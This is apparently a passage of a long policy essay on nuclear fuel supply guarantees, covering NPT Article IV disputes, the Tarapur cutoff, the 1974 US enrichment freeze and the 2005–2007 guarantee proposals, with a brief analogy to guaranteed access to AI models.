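# Nuclear fuel supply guarantees and what they suggest about guaranteed access to AI

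## What problem were fuel guarantees meant to solve?

A nuclear fuel supply guarantee is a commitment that a state will get fuel for its reactors if its normal supplier stops delivering for political reasons. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, have worked on such commitments since the 1970s. They want reactors to keep running. They also want fewer countries to build uranium enrichment plants, because a country that can enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* lists three existing schemes approved by the IAEA: a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a reserve at Angarsk in Russia and a British guarantee of enrichment services.

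States or companies with the most capable AI models could offer a similar bargain, promising access to countries that would otherwise spend heavily on training their own. Whether the promise would change their plans depends on why they want their own models. Governments have argued over the equivalent question in nuclear fuel for about fifty years.

### From the mine to the reactor

Miners dig uranium out as ore or, more often now, pump liquid through the deposit to dissolve it. A processing plant turns the uranium into a powder called yellowcake. Enrichment plants need uranium as a gas, so a step called conversion turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a reactor's chain reaction, but most power reactors need 3% to 5%. Enrichment raises the share, and uranium enriched to less than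 20% counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU). A fabrication plant then turns the enriched gas into solid pellets, seals them in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies, which spend about three years in the reactor. A few reactor designs, such as Canada's Candu, run on unenriched uranium.

A state can buy every one of these steps. *A guide*, Maden's introduction to the fuel cycle, gives the example of uranium mined in Australia, converted in Canada, enriched in Britain and fabricated in Sweden for a reactor in South Africa. Most uranium is sold under contracts of 3 to 15 years. Enrichment is sold in separative work units (SWU), which Centrus Energy's *Uranium Enrichment* describes as the level of effort needed to raise the concentration of uranium-235. Enriching uranium to a higher level takes more SWU.

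Far fewer suppliers handle the steps after uranium mining. More than a dozen countries produce uranium, but the U.S. Department of Energy counts only three conversion plants outside Russia and China. Enrichment is about as concentrated. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, four entities control roughly 95% of commercial capacity, and Russia's state company Rosatom alone controls 44%. This concentration affects large countries too. American enrichment plants cannot meet the needs of American reactors, as Maden notes, and when the United States passed a law in 2024 banning imports of Russian LEU until the end of 2040, Russia responded by restricting exports to the United States.

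A guarantee that covers only LEU doesn't solve the separate problem of fabrication. LEU must be made into fuel assemblies, whose design differs by reactor type, and the company that built the reactor usually supplies the first loads. A state that received LEU in an emergency would still have to find a fabricator able and willing to make assemblies for its particular reactor.

### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

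Commercial plants enrich uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate lighter from heavier atoms. A country that has mastered this technology can use it to make either reactor fuel or weapons material, which is the main point of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021). Making weapons material requires enriching the uranium further.

Reactor fuel is also closer to weapons-grade uranium than the percentages suggest. Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 5% takes about 70% of the total effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), an explainer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. A state that makes its own reactor fuel is therefore much nearer to a weapon than a state that buys fuel, even if its government has never wanted one.

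Guarantees appealed to suppliers because nobody can make a practical weapon from low-enriched uranium (LEU) itself. Suppliers could sell LEU freely without sharing the enrichment plants that produce it, so customers could generate all the electricity they needed while gaining almost no military potential.

### What Article IV grants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty in this field, does not ban new enrichment plants, although a ban would have been the simplest remedy. Under the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, five states count as nuclear-weapon states and all other parties give up nuclear weapons. Article IV is part of what those other parties get in return. Its first paragraph protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid the spread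 and acquisition of nuclear weapons. In the second paragraph, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

Neither paragraph mentions enrichment. Two separate disputes have grown out of that omission, and diplomats often run them together.

One question is whether a state may enrich uranium at all. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that it generally may, provided it does not use the technology to make weapons. Goodman spent 30 years working on nuclear policy at the US State Department, which did not want more enrichment plants. The evidence is fairly direct. While the Non-Proliferation Treaty was being negotiated, the United States told other governments that it did not prohibit enrichment under IAEA inspection, and the Johnson administration told the US Senate the same in 1968.

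The other dispute is about whether anybody has to help, and here the negotiating record supports the suppliers. Goodman recounts that some governments proposed amendments that would have named a right to fuel-cycle technology and obliged suppliers to deliver fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The treaty therefore left states free to enrich uranium without assuring fuel to those that chose not to. That is close to the worst combination for anyone hoping to limit the number of enrichment plants, and fuel guarantees are in effect an attempt to add the missing assurance later.

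At the 2026 conference to review the NPT, governments still disagreed about whether the treaty gives states a right to enrich uranium. According to an automatic transcript of one committee session (United Nations, 2026), Britain said the treaty confers no standalone right to enrichment, while Iran rejected any conditions on peaceful use. Iran's Mission to the UN in Vienna has claimed "an inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle". Russia's delegate argued in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* that the treaty places no limit on the fuel cycle or the level of enrichment, provided the material stays under inspection and out of weapons. By contrast, Sokolski, in *Can the NPT keep nuclear weapons from spreading?*, wants governments to start interpreting the treaty as prohibiting fuel-making by states without nuclear weapons. Sokolski also reports that the American representative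 told the conference there was no "inalienable right" to enrich.

The British position is narrower than it sounds, because a state can lack a special entitlement to enrich and still be free to do it. Goodman reaches roughly the same conclusion. Sokolski's reading would be a real change, and it is hard to reconcile with what the United States said in the 1960s. The conference closed on 22 May without settling these questions or agreeing on a document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) puts much of the blame on a quarrel between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iranian weapons, not Article IV.

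### What safeguards can and cannot assure

If states may enrich uranium, safeguards are the protection against misuse. Under safeguards, the IAEA inspects facilities and accounts for nuclear material to check that none is diverted to weapons. Article III of the treaty requires them for every party without nuclear weapons. Safeguards give other governments grounds to presume that an inspected activity is peaceful, and for most countries most of the time that has been enough.

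It holds best for material and sites that a state has declared. In 2003, as Goodman recounts, the IAEA confirmed allegations that Iran was carrying out nuclear activities it had never declared, so inspections of declared sites had not been enough. An additional protocol to the standard inspection agreement gives inspectors wider access, but governments disagree about whether it is optional. In the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), another automatic transcript, the European Union calls the protocol part of the current standard and the Arab Group calls it voluntary. In the mid-2000s, when Brazil had just opened a centrifuge plant, Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reported that some specialists questioned whether the inspection methods for centrifuge plants could rule out undeclared activity. IAEA officials were reportedly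 confident in their plan for the Brazilian site.

Inspectors also need the state to let them in. In April, Yeaw (2026) complained in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* that Iran had refused for nearly a year to give the IAEA critical access to its highly enriched uranium, or information about it. The European Union told the conference that, as a result, the agency could not rule out diversion.

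Another worry is that a government could run a civilian fuel plant under full inspection for twenty years and then, after a change of leadership or a war nearby, withdraw from the treaty and use the plant for a weapons programme. Specialists call this "breakout". Inspection cannot rule it out, because safeguards cover only what a state is doing now. Inspectors might give warning, but they have no power to close the plant. For people who take breakout seriously, better inspection is only a partial answer, and the number of countries with enrichment plants also matters a good deal.

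### The argument for guarantees

The idea that nuclear technology might be safer under shared control goes back to 1946, when the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. Other governments thought the plan too idealistic. According to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, substantial talks on sharing the fuel cycle began only after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from its civilian program. The efforts of the 1970s and 1980s failed because suppliers felt no urgency and governments disagreed about sharing technology and giving up national control of their plants. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived the subject in 2003. A year later, US President George W. Bush proposed reliable access to reactor fuel for countries that would renounce enrichment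 and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel).

Without the diplomatic language, the reasoning behind these proposals is short:

1. States build enrichment plants because they fear that a supplier will cut off their fuel for political reasons.
2. A credible guarantee of fuel removes that fear.
3. So once there is a credible guarantee, fewer states will enrich.

Suppliers usually also argue, as Goodman reports, that a state that can rely on the market avoids the cost and technical difficulty of building an enrichment plant. This supports the case for guarantees, because if enrichment at home is expensive, a state needs a strong reason to do it, and fear of a cutoff is a plausible one.

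The argument for fuel guarantees holds if fear of a cutoff is the deciding reason for some states to enrich uranium, and if the guarantee reaches those states in time. That is a modest claim and probably a fair one. But a guarantee could work as intended and still have no effect on the most worrying enrichment programs, if the governments behind them have other reasons to enrich.

The second premise depends on the guarantee being credible, and the governments able to offer guaranteed fuel are mostly the ones whose reliability is in question. Russia set itself a high standard in a 2007 paper to the IAEA, quoted by Loukianova, which said that the customer must be sure of its fuel "whatever the turn of events". But the same sentence limits the assurance to countries that comply with their non-proliferation commitments, and somebody has to judge compliance. A state that expects to be judged non-compliant,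 fairly or unfairly, gets little reassurance from the promise. ElBaradei proposed putting the IAEA between supplier and customer so that the decision would not rest with a single rival government.

States' reactions to the 2004 proposal are the first sign of a problem with the overall argument. Goodman recounts that some suspected an attempt to deprive them of their right to the technology. If they had cared only about fuel, they would have negotiated the terms.

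### Four reasons to enrich at home

Fear of a cutoff is one of at least four motives that could lead a state to want its own plant.

Fuel guarantees are based on the assumption that governments pursue enrichment to secure their fuel supply. A government with reactors but no enrichment depends on a handful of foreign sellers, most of them tied to states whose foreign policies may conflict with its own. A guarantee addresses that risk directly. If it fails to reassure such a government, the problem is its terms or the guarantor's reputation, and negotiators can try to improve both.

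Hedging means keeping a civilian capability partly because it would shorten the path to a weapon, even if the state has not decided to build one. Delivered fuel cannot satisfy this motive, because the state values the enrichment plant itself and the LEU is a by-product. A guarantee might still help other governments put pressure on the state, because refusing good terms would make its civilian justification harder to defend.

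A third motive combines status with rights. Squassoni and Fite judged that prestige was still a main reason for Brazil and Argentina to go on developing their fuel cycles, years after both had ended their weapons programs. They also describe a complaint that the restrictions suppliers proposed in 2004 would create a class of states without nuclear weapons that were "trusted" with sensitive technology, and exclude the rest. A fuel guarantee cannot admit a state to that class. If the state must give up national enrichment to qualify, the guarantee may well make the grievance worse. Without that condition it gives less offence, but it still only helps a country buy fuel when the country wants to produce it.

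A state may want to enrich uranium for industrial gain, hoping to save money on fuel, build up skills or sell enrichment abroad. Brazil's science minister spoke in the mid-2000s of joining the few countries able to supply the world's reactors. A fuel guarantee does little for a would-be exporter, and may even shrink its market by making foreign fuel more dependable. A guarantee can help a state that only wants cheap fuel, though ordinary trade often provides that already. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* describes a significant over-supply of enrichment capacity in recent years. A share in a jointly owned plant would come closer to what an aspiring producer wants because it pays dividends, but such an investment goes beyond a promise of fuel.

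Governments seek their own fuel cycles from mixed motives, and they have reason to talk mostly about the respectable ones. Squassoni and Fite trace Brazil's 1975 agreement to buy a complete fuel cycle from West Germany to the 1973 oil shocks, competition with Argentina for prestige, and the Nixon administration's announcement that the United States would soon stop taking new orders for enriched fuel. A guarantee in 1975 could have addressed the American announcement but not the competition with Argentina.

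## How often have suppliers cut off nuclear fuel?

The American announcement that unsettled Brazil in 1974 also affected customers in Europe and Asia, and it was the first big shock to the nuclear fuel trade. Like most later interruptions, it was not a simple cutoff. Suppliers have run short of capacity, delayed shipments, changed their conditions and refused to supply particular countries, sometimes for commercial reasons and sometimes for plainly political ones. Very few reactors produced less electricity as a result.

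### The American order book closes

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. Squassoni, in *Looking Back*, attributes this partly to unfair business practices: the government sold LEU below cost and discouraged foreign enrichment ventures.

The trouble began in May 1973, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the three American plants, changed its contract rules to make utilities place orders eight years before their first delivery. It set a deadline of 30 June 1974 for reactors that would need fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982. The oil shock came a few months after the rule change, and governments sped up their nuclear plans. By the deadline, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the AEC had signed contracts to fuel reactors totalling 273,000 megawatts and held requests for another 91,000. Even at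 full capacity, its plants could fuel only about 320,000 megawatts.

The AEC stopped signing contracts on 9 June. In August it offered firm contracts for all 15 outstanding American requests and for 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators let utilities recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, which would reduce the demand for enrichment. President Nixon promised on 6 August that the United States would supply those customers in any event. He left office three days later, and the AEC then stopped taking long-term orders.

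In 1974, customers lost their places in a queue for fuel they wanted from 1978 onwards, mainly because capacity was short. No reactor ran out of fuel that year. Politics also affected who got the places. During the freeze, the AEC signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them, and officials later moved five contracts from Japan to France, West Germany and Spain. American agreements promised foreign customers "equitable access", which the US government had until then explained as first come, first served.

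The shortage was smaller than the contracts suggested, because customers had ordered fuel faster than they could use it. Five years later, a commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports, asked the Energy Department's head of uranium, Bill Voigt, whether this had been clear. Voigt agreed that it had, according to the unofficial transcript, NRC's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979). In 1975 the government had let utilities postpone or cancel their orders free of charge.

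Another interruption had a bureaucratic cause. In 1975, the United States exported no LEU for nine months while the two agencies that had replaced the AEC sorted out their responsibilities, according to Squassoni.

By mid-1979, utilities had cancelled American contracts worth about $1 billion for six German reactors and one Spanish one. Voigt accepted that the West German government had pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company, but the utilities had also told him they doubted they could get their fuel out of the United States. The American supplier charged about $89 per SWU and the competitors they chose charged $20 to $30 more, so some of the utilities were probably paying a premium for reliability.

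Urenco and its French-led rival Eurodif were already under way when the AEC stopped taking new enrichment orders, but that decision made them look like wise investments. The Brazilian physicist Goldemberg (2007) writes in *Is Brazil Setting a Bad Example in Enriching Uranium?* that supply interruptions to Brazil in 1974 and Iran in 1979 also strengthened those countries' decisions to enrich.

### Tarapur

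The clearest political cutoff happened at Tarapur, a power station near Bombay with two American-built reactors of 160 megawatts each. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply the station's enriched uranium until 1993, and a 1971 agreement put the station under safeguards.

The deliveries continued after India's nuclear test in May 1974. In 1978, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred nuclear exports to any country without recognised nuclear-weapon status unless that country accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. Tarapur was under inspection, but India had never joined the NPT and would not open its other facilities, so it no longer qualified for the exports.

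American procedure delayed the fuel for two years. India asked for 19.8 tonnes in September 1978 and a similar amount a year later. In August 1979 the NRC asked the State Department how a change of government in India affected the case, and the department replied the following May (State Department, 1980). By then the US government wanted closer ties with India because of the crises in Afghanistan and Iran, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980). President Carter authorised both shipments, 39,718 kg in all, on 19 June 1980. According to ThePrint, the 1978 act allowed Congress to block the sale if both houses voted against it. The House voted to block it, but the measure narrowly failed in the Senate.

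Only one of the two shipments arrived. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, explained the dispute to the upper house of parliament in October 1982 (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). India argued that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963. The Americans answered that Congress would not accept this. Rao did not want to cancel the agreement, because India needed the fuel and liked some of the other terms.

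In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, under the 1963 terms. India agreed, but France then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, which India had already refused to give the Americans. One member of parliament complained that India had been "taken for a ride". India and France reached a settlement, and French fuel arrived in May 1983.

France also stopped supplying Tarapur in 1993, when the arrangement expired. Some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). China supplied the station next. By then it was harder to find a seller, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), through which the main exporting countries coordinate their rules, had adopted the American condition of full-scope safeguards in 1992. When Russia shipped fuel to Tarapur in 2001,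 the US State Department said this violated Russia's commitments to the group, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*.

Tarapur came closest to stopping in 2006. India asked the United States for fuel, but American law still prevented a sale, so Russia supplied a limited amount under an NSG exception for safety, according to the Indian Embassy (2006) in Washington. Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006) reported that, according to Indian officials, the station urgently needed the fuel to avoid shutting down. That August, members of parliament asked whether the station had been severely short of fuel and how far its output had fallen. The government's written answer, Lok Sabha's *Supply of Low Enriched Uranium by Russia* (2006), gives no figure and states only that the Russian fuel would allow the station to sustain production.

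According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a US law of December 2006 let the president exempt India from several of the old requirements, and the two governments announced a new cooperation agreement in 2007. India's demands in those talks are good evidence of what a government wants after a cutoff, and a renewed American promise to deliver was evidently not enough. Squassoni lists three demands: help in building a strategic reserve of fuel, a supply agreement with the IAEA, and an American commitment to find other suppliers if the United States stopped deliveries for any reason. India also insisted on a right to take "corrective measures", which neither side defined in public. Observers took the phrase to mean that India could withdraw some of its own reactors from inspection.

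### The first attempts at a remedy

Besides tightening the rules, the 1978 act proposed an International Nuclear Fuel Authority and an interim stockpile, but neither was set up. They were meant to ensure that countries that accepted the new rules could count on their supply of low-enriched uranium.

Governments also studied the problem together in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from October 1977 to February 1980 and examined how countries could use nuclear energy without spreading the means to make weapons. In a closing communiqué, reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin, participants said they had found technical, legal and institutional ways to strengthen assurances of supply while minimising the risk of proliferation, but the communiqué did not commit anyone to deliver fuel.

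The IAEA set up its Committee on Assurances of Supply in 1980 to turn such ideas into rules. The committee was open to every member state and worked by consensus, and it met until 1987 without agreeing on the principles that should govern nuclear trade. The dispute was much the same as the one over Tarapur. Suppliers wanted assured supply to depend on non-proliferation commitments. Many importing countries refused to go beyond the commitments they had already made, because they wanted protection from suppliers adding conditions later.

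Outside events also took away the pressure to compromise. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, nuclear power grew much more slowly, and the expected competition for fuel never came. An expert group that reviewed the earlier efforts for the agency also blamed weak economic incentives, national pride and hopes of technological spin-offs (IAEA, 2005).

### Russian fuel since 2022

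Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained the nuclear fuel trade in a different way. Rosatom sells finished fuel assemblies as well as enrichment, and most operators of Russian-designed reactors bought their assemblies from it.

The customers moved first. Ukraine stopped buying Russian fuel and turned to Westinghouse, an American company that had been testing its fuel assemblies in Ukrainian reactors since 2005. Utilities in Finland, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria also signed contracts with Westinghouse, and the Finnish and Bulgarian operators began loading its fuel in 2024. The early work in Ukraine made a great difference because a replacement assembly needs the national regulator's approval, and a utility starting from nothing in 2022 would have waited years.

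The American ban on Russian LEU, which became law in 2024, was also a buyer's decision. It allows waivers until January 2028 for utilities that cannot find another source. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting exports to the United States. That is a better example of a political interruption by a supplier, though Russia still allowed shipments under individual licences. Together, the two measures did not stop supply suddenly, and utilities had stocks to draw on. The harder test will come when the waivers run out, about a year from now.

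Governments also took part in the adjustment. At the COP28 climate conference in December 2023, several of them made a joint commitment on secure fuel supply. In *Joint industry statement on the multilateral statement*, by Gorman, Arai and colleagues, industry associations from North America, Europe and Japan welcomed the commitment as a continuation of work the G7 countries had begun that spring.

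### Is the market already the best guarantee?

The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* states that no disruption of supply has ever led to a loss of electricity generation. The association, the nuclear industry's trade body, first issued the paper in 2006 and later updated it. The paper describes four major disruptions with technical or commercial causes: failures in conversion supply, a fire at an Australian producer's plant, a flood at a Canadian mine and bad weather that delayed Russian exports. Buyers and sellers dealt with all four in the ordinary way.

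This record is partly due to how easily utilities can stockpile nuclear fuel, which takes up little space and costs little compared with the electricity it produces. Most utilities also buy from several suppliers. A gas-fired power station can run short of fuel within days of a cutoff, while a reactor that has just refuelled can operate for a year or more.

The claim that no electricity was ever lost is too strong, however. Squassoni agrees that Tarapur never stopped for lack of fuel, but she reports that India ran short of domestic uranium after the NSG's 1992 decision closed off imports, and had to run some of its other reactors at much lower capacity. The World Nuclear Association could fairly reply that no supplier broke a contract to fuel those reactors, but India still lost electricity because exporting governments had agreed not to sell it uranium.

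Competition among suppliers helps a customer when one refuses and another is willing to sell, but India's experience also shows that it helps much less when the main suppliers adopt the same rule. Even Tarapur's replacement fuel came less from the market than from government decisions that could have gone the other way. France supplied fuel at the suggestion of the United States, and Russia delivered fuel in 2001 over US objections.

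Counting stopped reactors also misses some of the disadvantages of dependence. GAO warned in 1975 that if other countries found new sources of enrichment, the United States might lose the leverage that a dominant supplier has over international nuclear policy. If a government gives in to that leverage and changes its policy to keep its fuel supply, its reactors keep running and there is no interruption to count.

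The market is probably the best protection for a country on good terms with most exporters, as most countries with reactors are. It offers less to a country that expects several suppliers to turn against it at once. Yet nearly all the proposals of the 2000s started from the market. Ruchkin, who represented Russia at the World Nuclear Association, notes in *International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk* that supplier states originated all of them, with any extra assurance as a last resort.

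The World Nuclear Association would release emergency fuel only after a political disruption unrelated to non-proliferation. This rule would have excluded the best-known political cutoff, in which the United States stopped supplying India's Tarapur plant because India refused full-scope safeguards. The rule sounds reasonable, since suppliers will not promise fuel to a country they suspect of building a bomb.

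## Did states have to give up enrichment to qualify?

Several of the suppliers' early proposals included a forgoing condition, which required a state to give up enriching uranium itself to qualify for guaranteed fuel. None of the three guarantees that the IAEA approved between 2009 and 2011 includes this condition. The sponsors dropped it, mostly during 2007, because even governments that had no enrichment plant and no immediate use for one refused to give up the option.

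### Who would have to give up what

Mohamed ElBaradei and George W. Bush both wanted fewer national enrichment plants, but they differed sharply on which countries should accept limits. ElBaradei's 2003 plan would have applied the same limit to every country by putting all enrichment and reprocessing plants under multinational control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, he set no non-proliferation requirements for taking part and wanted even countries outside the NPT to be included.

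Bush's proposal of February 2004 would have let countries that already enriched uranium continue. He asked the 40 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants. Fuel exporters would supply those states at a reasonable cost "so long as those states renounce enrichment and reprocessing". A state that made this promise and later changed its mind would struggle to find anyone to sell it the equipment.

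In June 2004 ElBaradei appointed a group of experts to study the options. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), arranges them on a scale. At one end, suppliers add promises to ordinary contracts. Further along, groups of governments or the IAEA back those promises. At the far end, countries own plants together, as the countries behind Urenco already did. Eurodif was a more cautious model because it enriched only in France and sent fuel to the foreign partners who had helped pay for the plant.

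The experts expected that a customer would probably have to give up enriching its own uranium and accept the additional protocol to receive any IAEA guarantee. This was milder than what Bush wanted, because the customer would renounce building and running enrichment plants at least for as long as the supply contract lasted, and could presumably reconsider afterwards. The experts left open how much research it could do during the contract.

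They also considered a binding rule that would confine enrichment to multinational plants. They wrote that this would change the NPT's original bargain, and that states without nuclear weapons would probably accept it only if it applied to all states and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps towards disarmament. The suppliers went on to offer fuel instead.

Argentina (2005) called the experts' report valuable but took the legal position that countries have a general right to develop technology "except where relinquished by agreement", and that in the NPT they had relinquished only nuclear weapons. On that reading, a supplier who wanted a country to give up enrichment was asking for a new concession and would have to offer something in return.

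### The proposals of 2005 to 2007

Ruchkin counts 13 proposals between September 2005 and June 2007. One was a European Union paper that suggested criteria for judging the others. The table covers the other 12, but treats Russia's general plan for fuel centres and its first centre, at Angarsk, as one proposal.

| Proposal | What it offered | What it asked about national enrichment |
|---|---|---|
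| US fuel reserve (September 2005) | LEU diluted from 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium | Customers forgo it |
| Russian fuel centres (January 2006) and Angarsk centre (2007) | Part-ownership of a company with assured access to Russian enrichment | Customers have no plants, in the draft; dropped in May 2007 |
| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, US (February 2006) | Fuel services, possibly including removal of used fuel | Customers renounce it; dropped in 2007 |
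| World Nuclear Association (May 2006) | Suppliers cover for one another, with a reserve behind them | Customers do not enrich |
| Six supplier countries (June 2006) | IAEA help in finding a replacement supplier | Customers are not pursuing it |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (September 2006) | $50 million towards a fuel bank owned by the IAEA | Meant for states without plants, but no renunciation |
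| Japan (September 2006) | Early warning of shortages at every step up to finished fuel | Nothing |
| Germany (May 2007) | A new enrichment plant under the IAEA on extraterritorial land | Nothing |
| Austria (May 2007) | International control of all nuclear fuel transactions | Equal access and equal control for all |
| Russian reserve at Angarsk (June 2007) | A stock of LEU for the IAEA to release | Nothing |
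| Britain (June 2007) | A government promise not to block enrichment exports | Nothing, in the version approved in 2011 |

Experts disagree about how many of these plans made forgoing enrichment a condition. Ruchkin writes that most did. The Congressional Research Service calls Bush's 2004 proposal the only one that asked states to explicitly renounce enrichment, although it describes the original Global Nuclear Energy Partnership in much the same terms. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a promise not to enrich in the future with a requirement that a state not be enriching now.

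Under the plan of the six supplier countries (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States), a customer whose supplier stopped delivering could go to the IAEA. The agency would first check that the cause was not commercial or technical. It would then check that the customer accepted full inspections and the additional protocol, met international safety and security standards, and was not pursuing sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. The plan did not define which parts were sensitive. If the customer passed these checks, the agency would help to arrange another supplier.

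A customer in this scheme did not have to sign away its right to enrich. But it would lose the guarantee as soon as it began work on a centrifuge plant, and because such plants take years to build, it would go years with neither the guarantee nor its own fuel. For a government that wanted to keep the option of enriching later, this was only a little better than a formal renunciation.

Rich countries disliked the idea too. Japan, which enriched on a small scale and thought it might export one day, complained that the six-country plan implied denying countries the right to use nuclear technology commercially. It also pointed out that the plan guaranteed only the supply of LEU, not the other steps needed to make fuel.

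The Nuclear Threat Initiative tried to avoid the argument. Holgate, then one of its vice-presidents, told an IAEA meeting in September 2006 that the $50 million came with two conditions: within two years, the agency had to approve the fuel bank and member states had to add $100 million. She described the likely customers as countries that had made a "sovereign choice" to buy their fuel abroad and so had no enrichment plants, and said nothing in the offer would limit anyone's rights. But Ruchkin lists a ban on domestic enrichment among the offer's conditions. Suspicious governments probably read it the same way, since even a specialist who favoured fuel guarantees did.

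Germany's plan relied on competition, so it did not require states to give up enrichment. A commercial consortium would run a new enrichment plant on land that belonged to no supplier, and the IAEA would decide who could buy from it. A government with access to this cheap fuel would find it harder to justify its own plant on commercial grounds. The Board of Governors, the 35-country body that had to approve any IAEA role, had not approved the plan by late 2012. Such a plant was always going to be harder to arrange than a fuel reserve beside an existing Russian plant.

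### How the condition disappeared

The Angarsk centre provides the best evidence of why sponsors gave way. Anton Khlopkov, a Moscow analyst whose study appears in Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), quotes a draft of the founding agreement that would have opened the centre only to countries that "do not have uranium enrichment facilities on their territory". During discussions at the IAEA, many states said they would not give up the right to enrich. Khlopkov names Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine.

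Hardly anyone suspected Australia or Canada of wanting a bomb. Both are large uranium exporters, as is Kazakhstan, and all three could conceivably have wanted to enrich their own uranium before selling it. Kazakhstan was also Russia's founding partner in the centre, so Russia could hardly insist that members give up enrichment. The negotiators struck out the clause requiring this shortly before the signing in May 2007. The final text says only that the centre is mainly for countries that are not developing enrichment at home, so it does not exclude those that are.

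Other sponsors retreated at about the same time. On 8 June 2007, G8 leaders said that taking part in any such scheme should be voluntary and should not stop a state from buying fuel on the ordinary market. Five days later, ElBaradei gave the Board a framework. Ruchkin reports that its criteria for releasing fuel would be the same for every state, whatever its fuel-cycle plans. In September, 16 countries signed the principles of the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which no longer included any renunciation. By 2010 the partnership had a new name and a mission statement under which members "would not give up any rights".

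### The objections and the replies

Potential customers had told the IAEA's staff much the same thing after the September 2006 meeting. According to Ruchkin, few if any were prepared to weaken their rights. Even those that did not need enrichment thought they might later. They also saw the NPT as a delicate balance between countries with and without nuclear weapons, and did not want further commitments for those without, which had already given up more.

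According to Yudin's introduction to the 2011 volume, some states also believed that the suppliers wanted to form a "cartel" and corner the market. They saw further discrimination in allowing some countries without weapons to enrich but not others, on top of the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and the rest.

By 2009 the argument had shifted to the word "sensitive". *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* (Harvey, 2010) describes an NPT meeting that May at which the non-aligned states, a large bloc of mainly African, Asian and South American countries, rejected any attempt to use the "alleged 'sensitivity'" of peaceful activities as a reason to discourage them. The G-77 (2009), another coalition of developing countries, was more diplomatic, asking for caution about the "underlying political dimensions" of the Russian reserve and for any scheme to respect the principle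 of non-discrimination.

Another worry was that suppliers would write the criteria and then change them. A clause in the British plan, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), suggests that this worry was reasonable. The supplier's government promises not to stop exports unless its international obligations or its own "published export licensing standards" require it to. Those standards include domestic law, and nothing in the model agreement prevents them from changing after signing. The government could apparently still stop exports because of a new law like the American act of 1978, which led the United States to stop supplying Tarapur.

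The sponsors mainly replied that nobody had to join. Russia promised in 2009 that its reserve would contain no requirement, "explicit or implicit", to give up any rights. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, added that the plan did not prevent countries from developing their own enrichment. According to the IAEA record, Russia repeated at the agency's General Conference the following year that it was imposing nothing on member states. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, went further and said that the IAEA's own fuel bank would "protect the rights of all states", as the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010) reported.

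They also defended calling enrichment and reprocessing "sensitive." Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* quotes an agency memo reminding member states that the Board itself had used that label when it set rules for technical assistance. Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told Horner that wanting the technology was not a sign of bad intentions, but that a later government might misuse it, and that spreading it more widely made it more likely to reach a country that would misuse it.

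These answers deal fairly well with the legal complaint but do much less to address the suspicion behind it, which was largely correct. Harvey, who is sympathetic to fuel banks, writes that the wary states "are not mistaken" in thinking that the sponsors mainly wanted to limit the number of national enrichment plants. An American official told Horner that non-proliferation was paramount for the United States. A government that knew this could accept that the scheme was voluntary at the time and still fear that refusing to use it would look suspicious ten years later.

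### The Board votes

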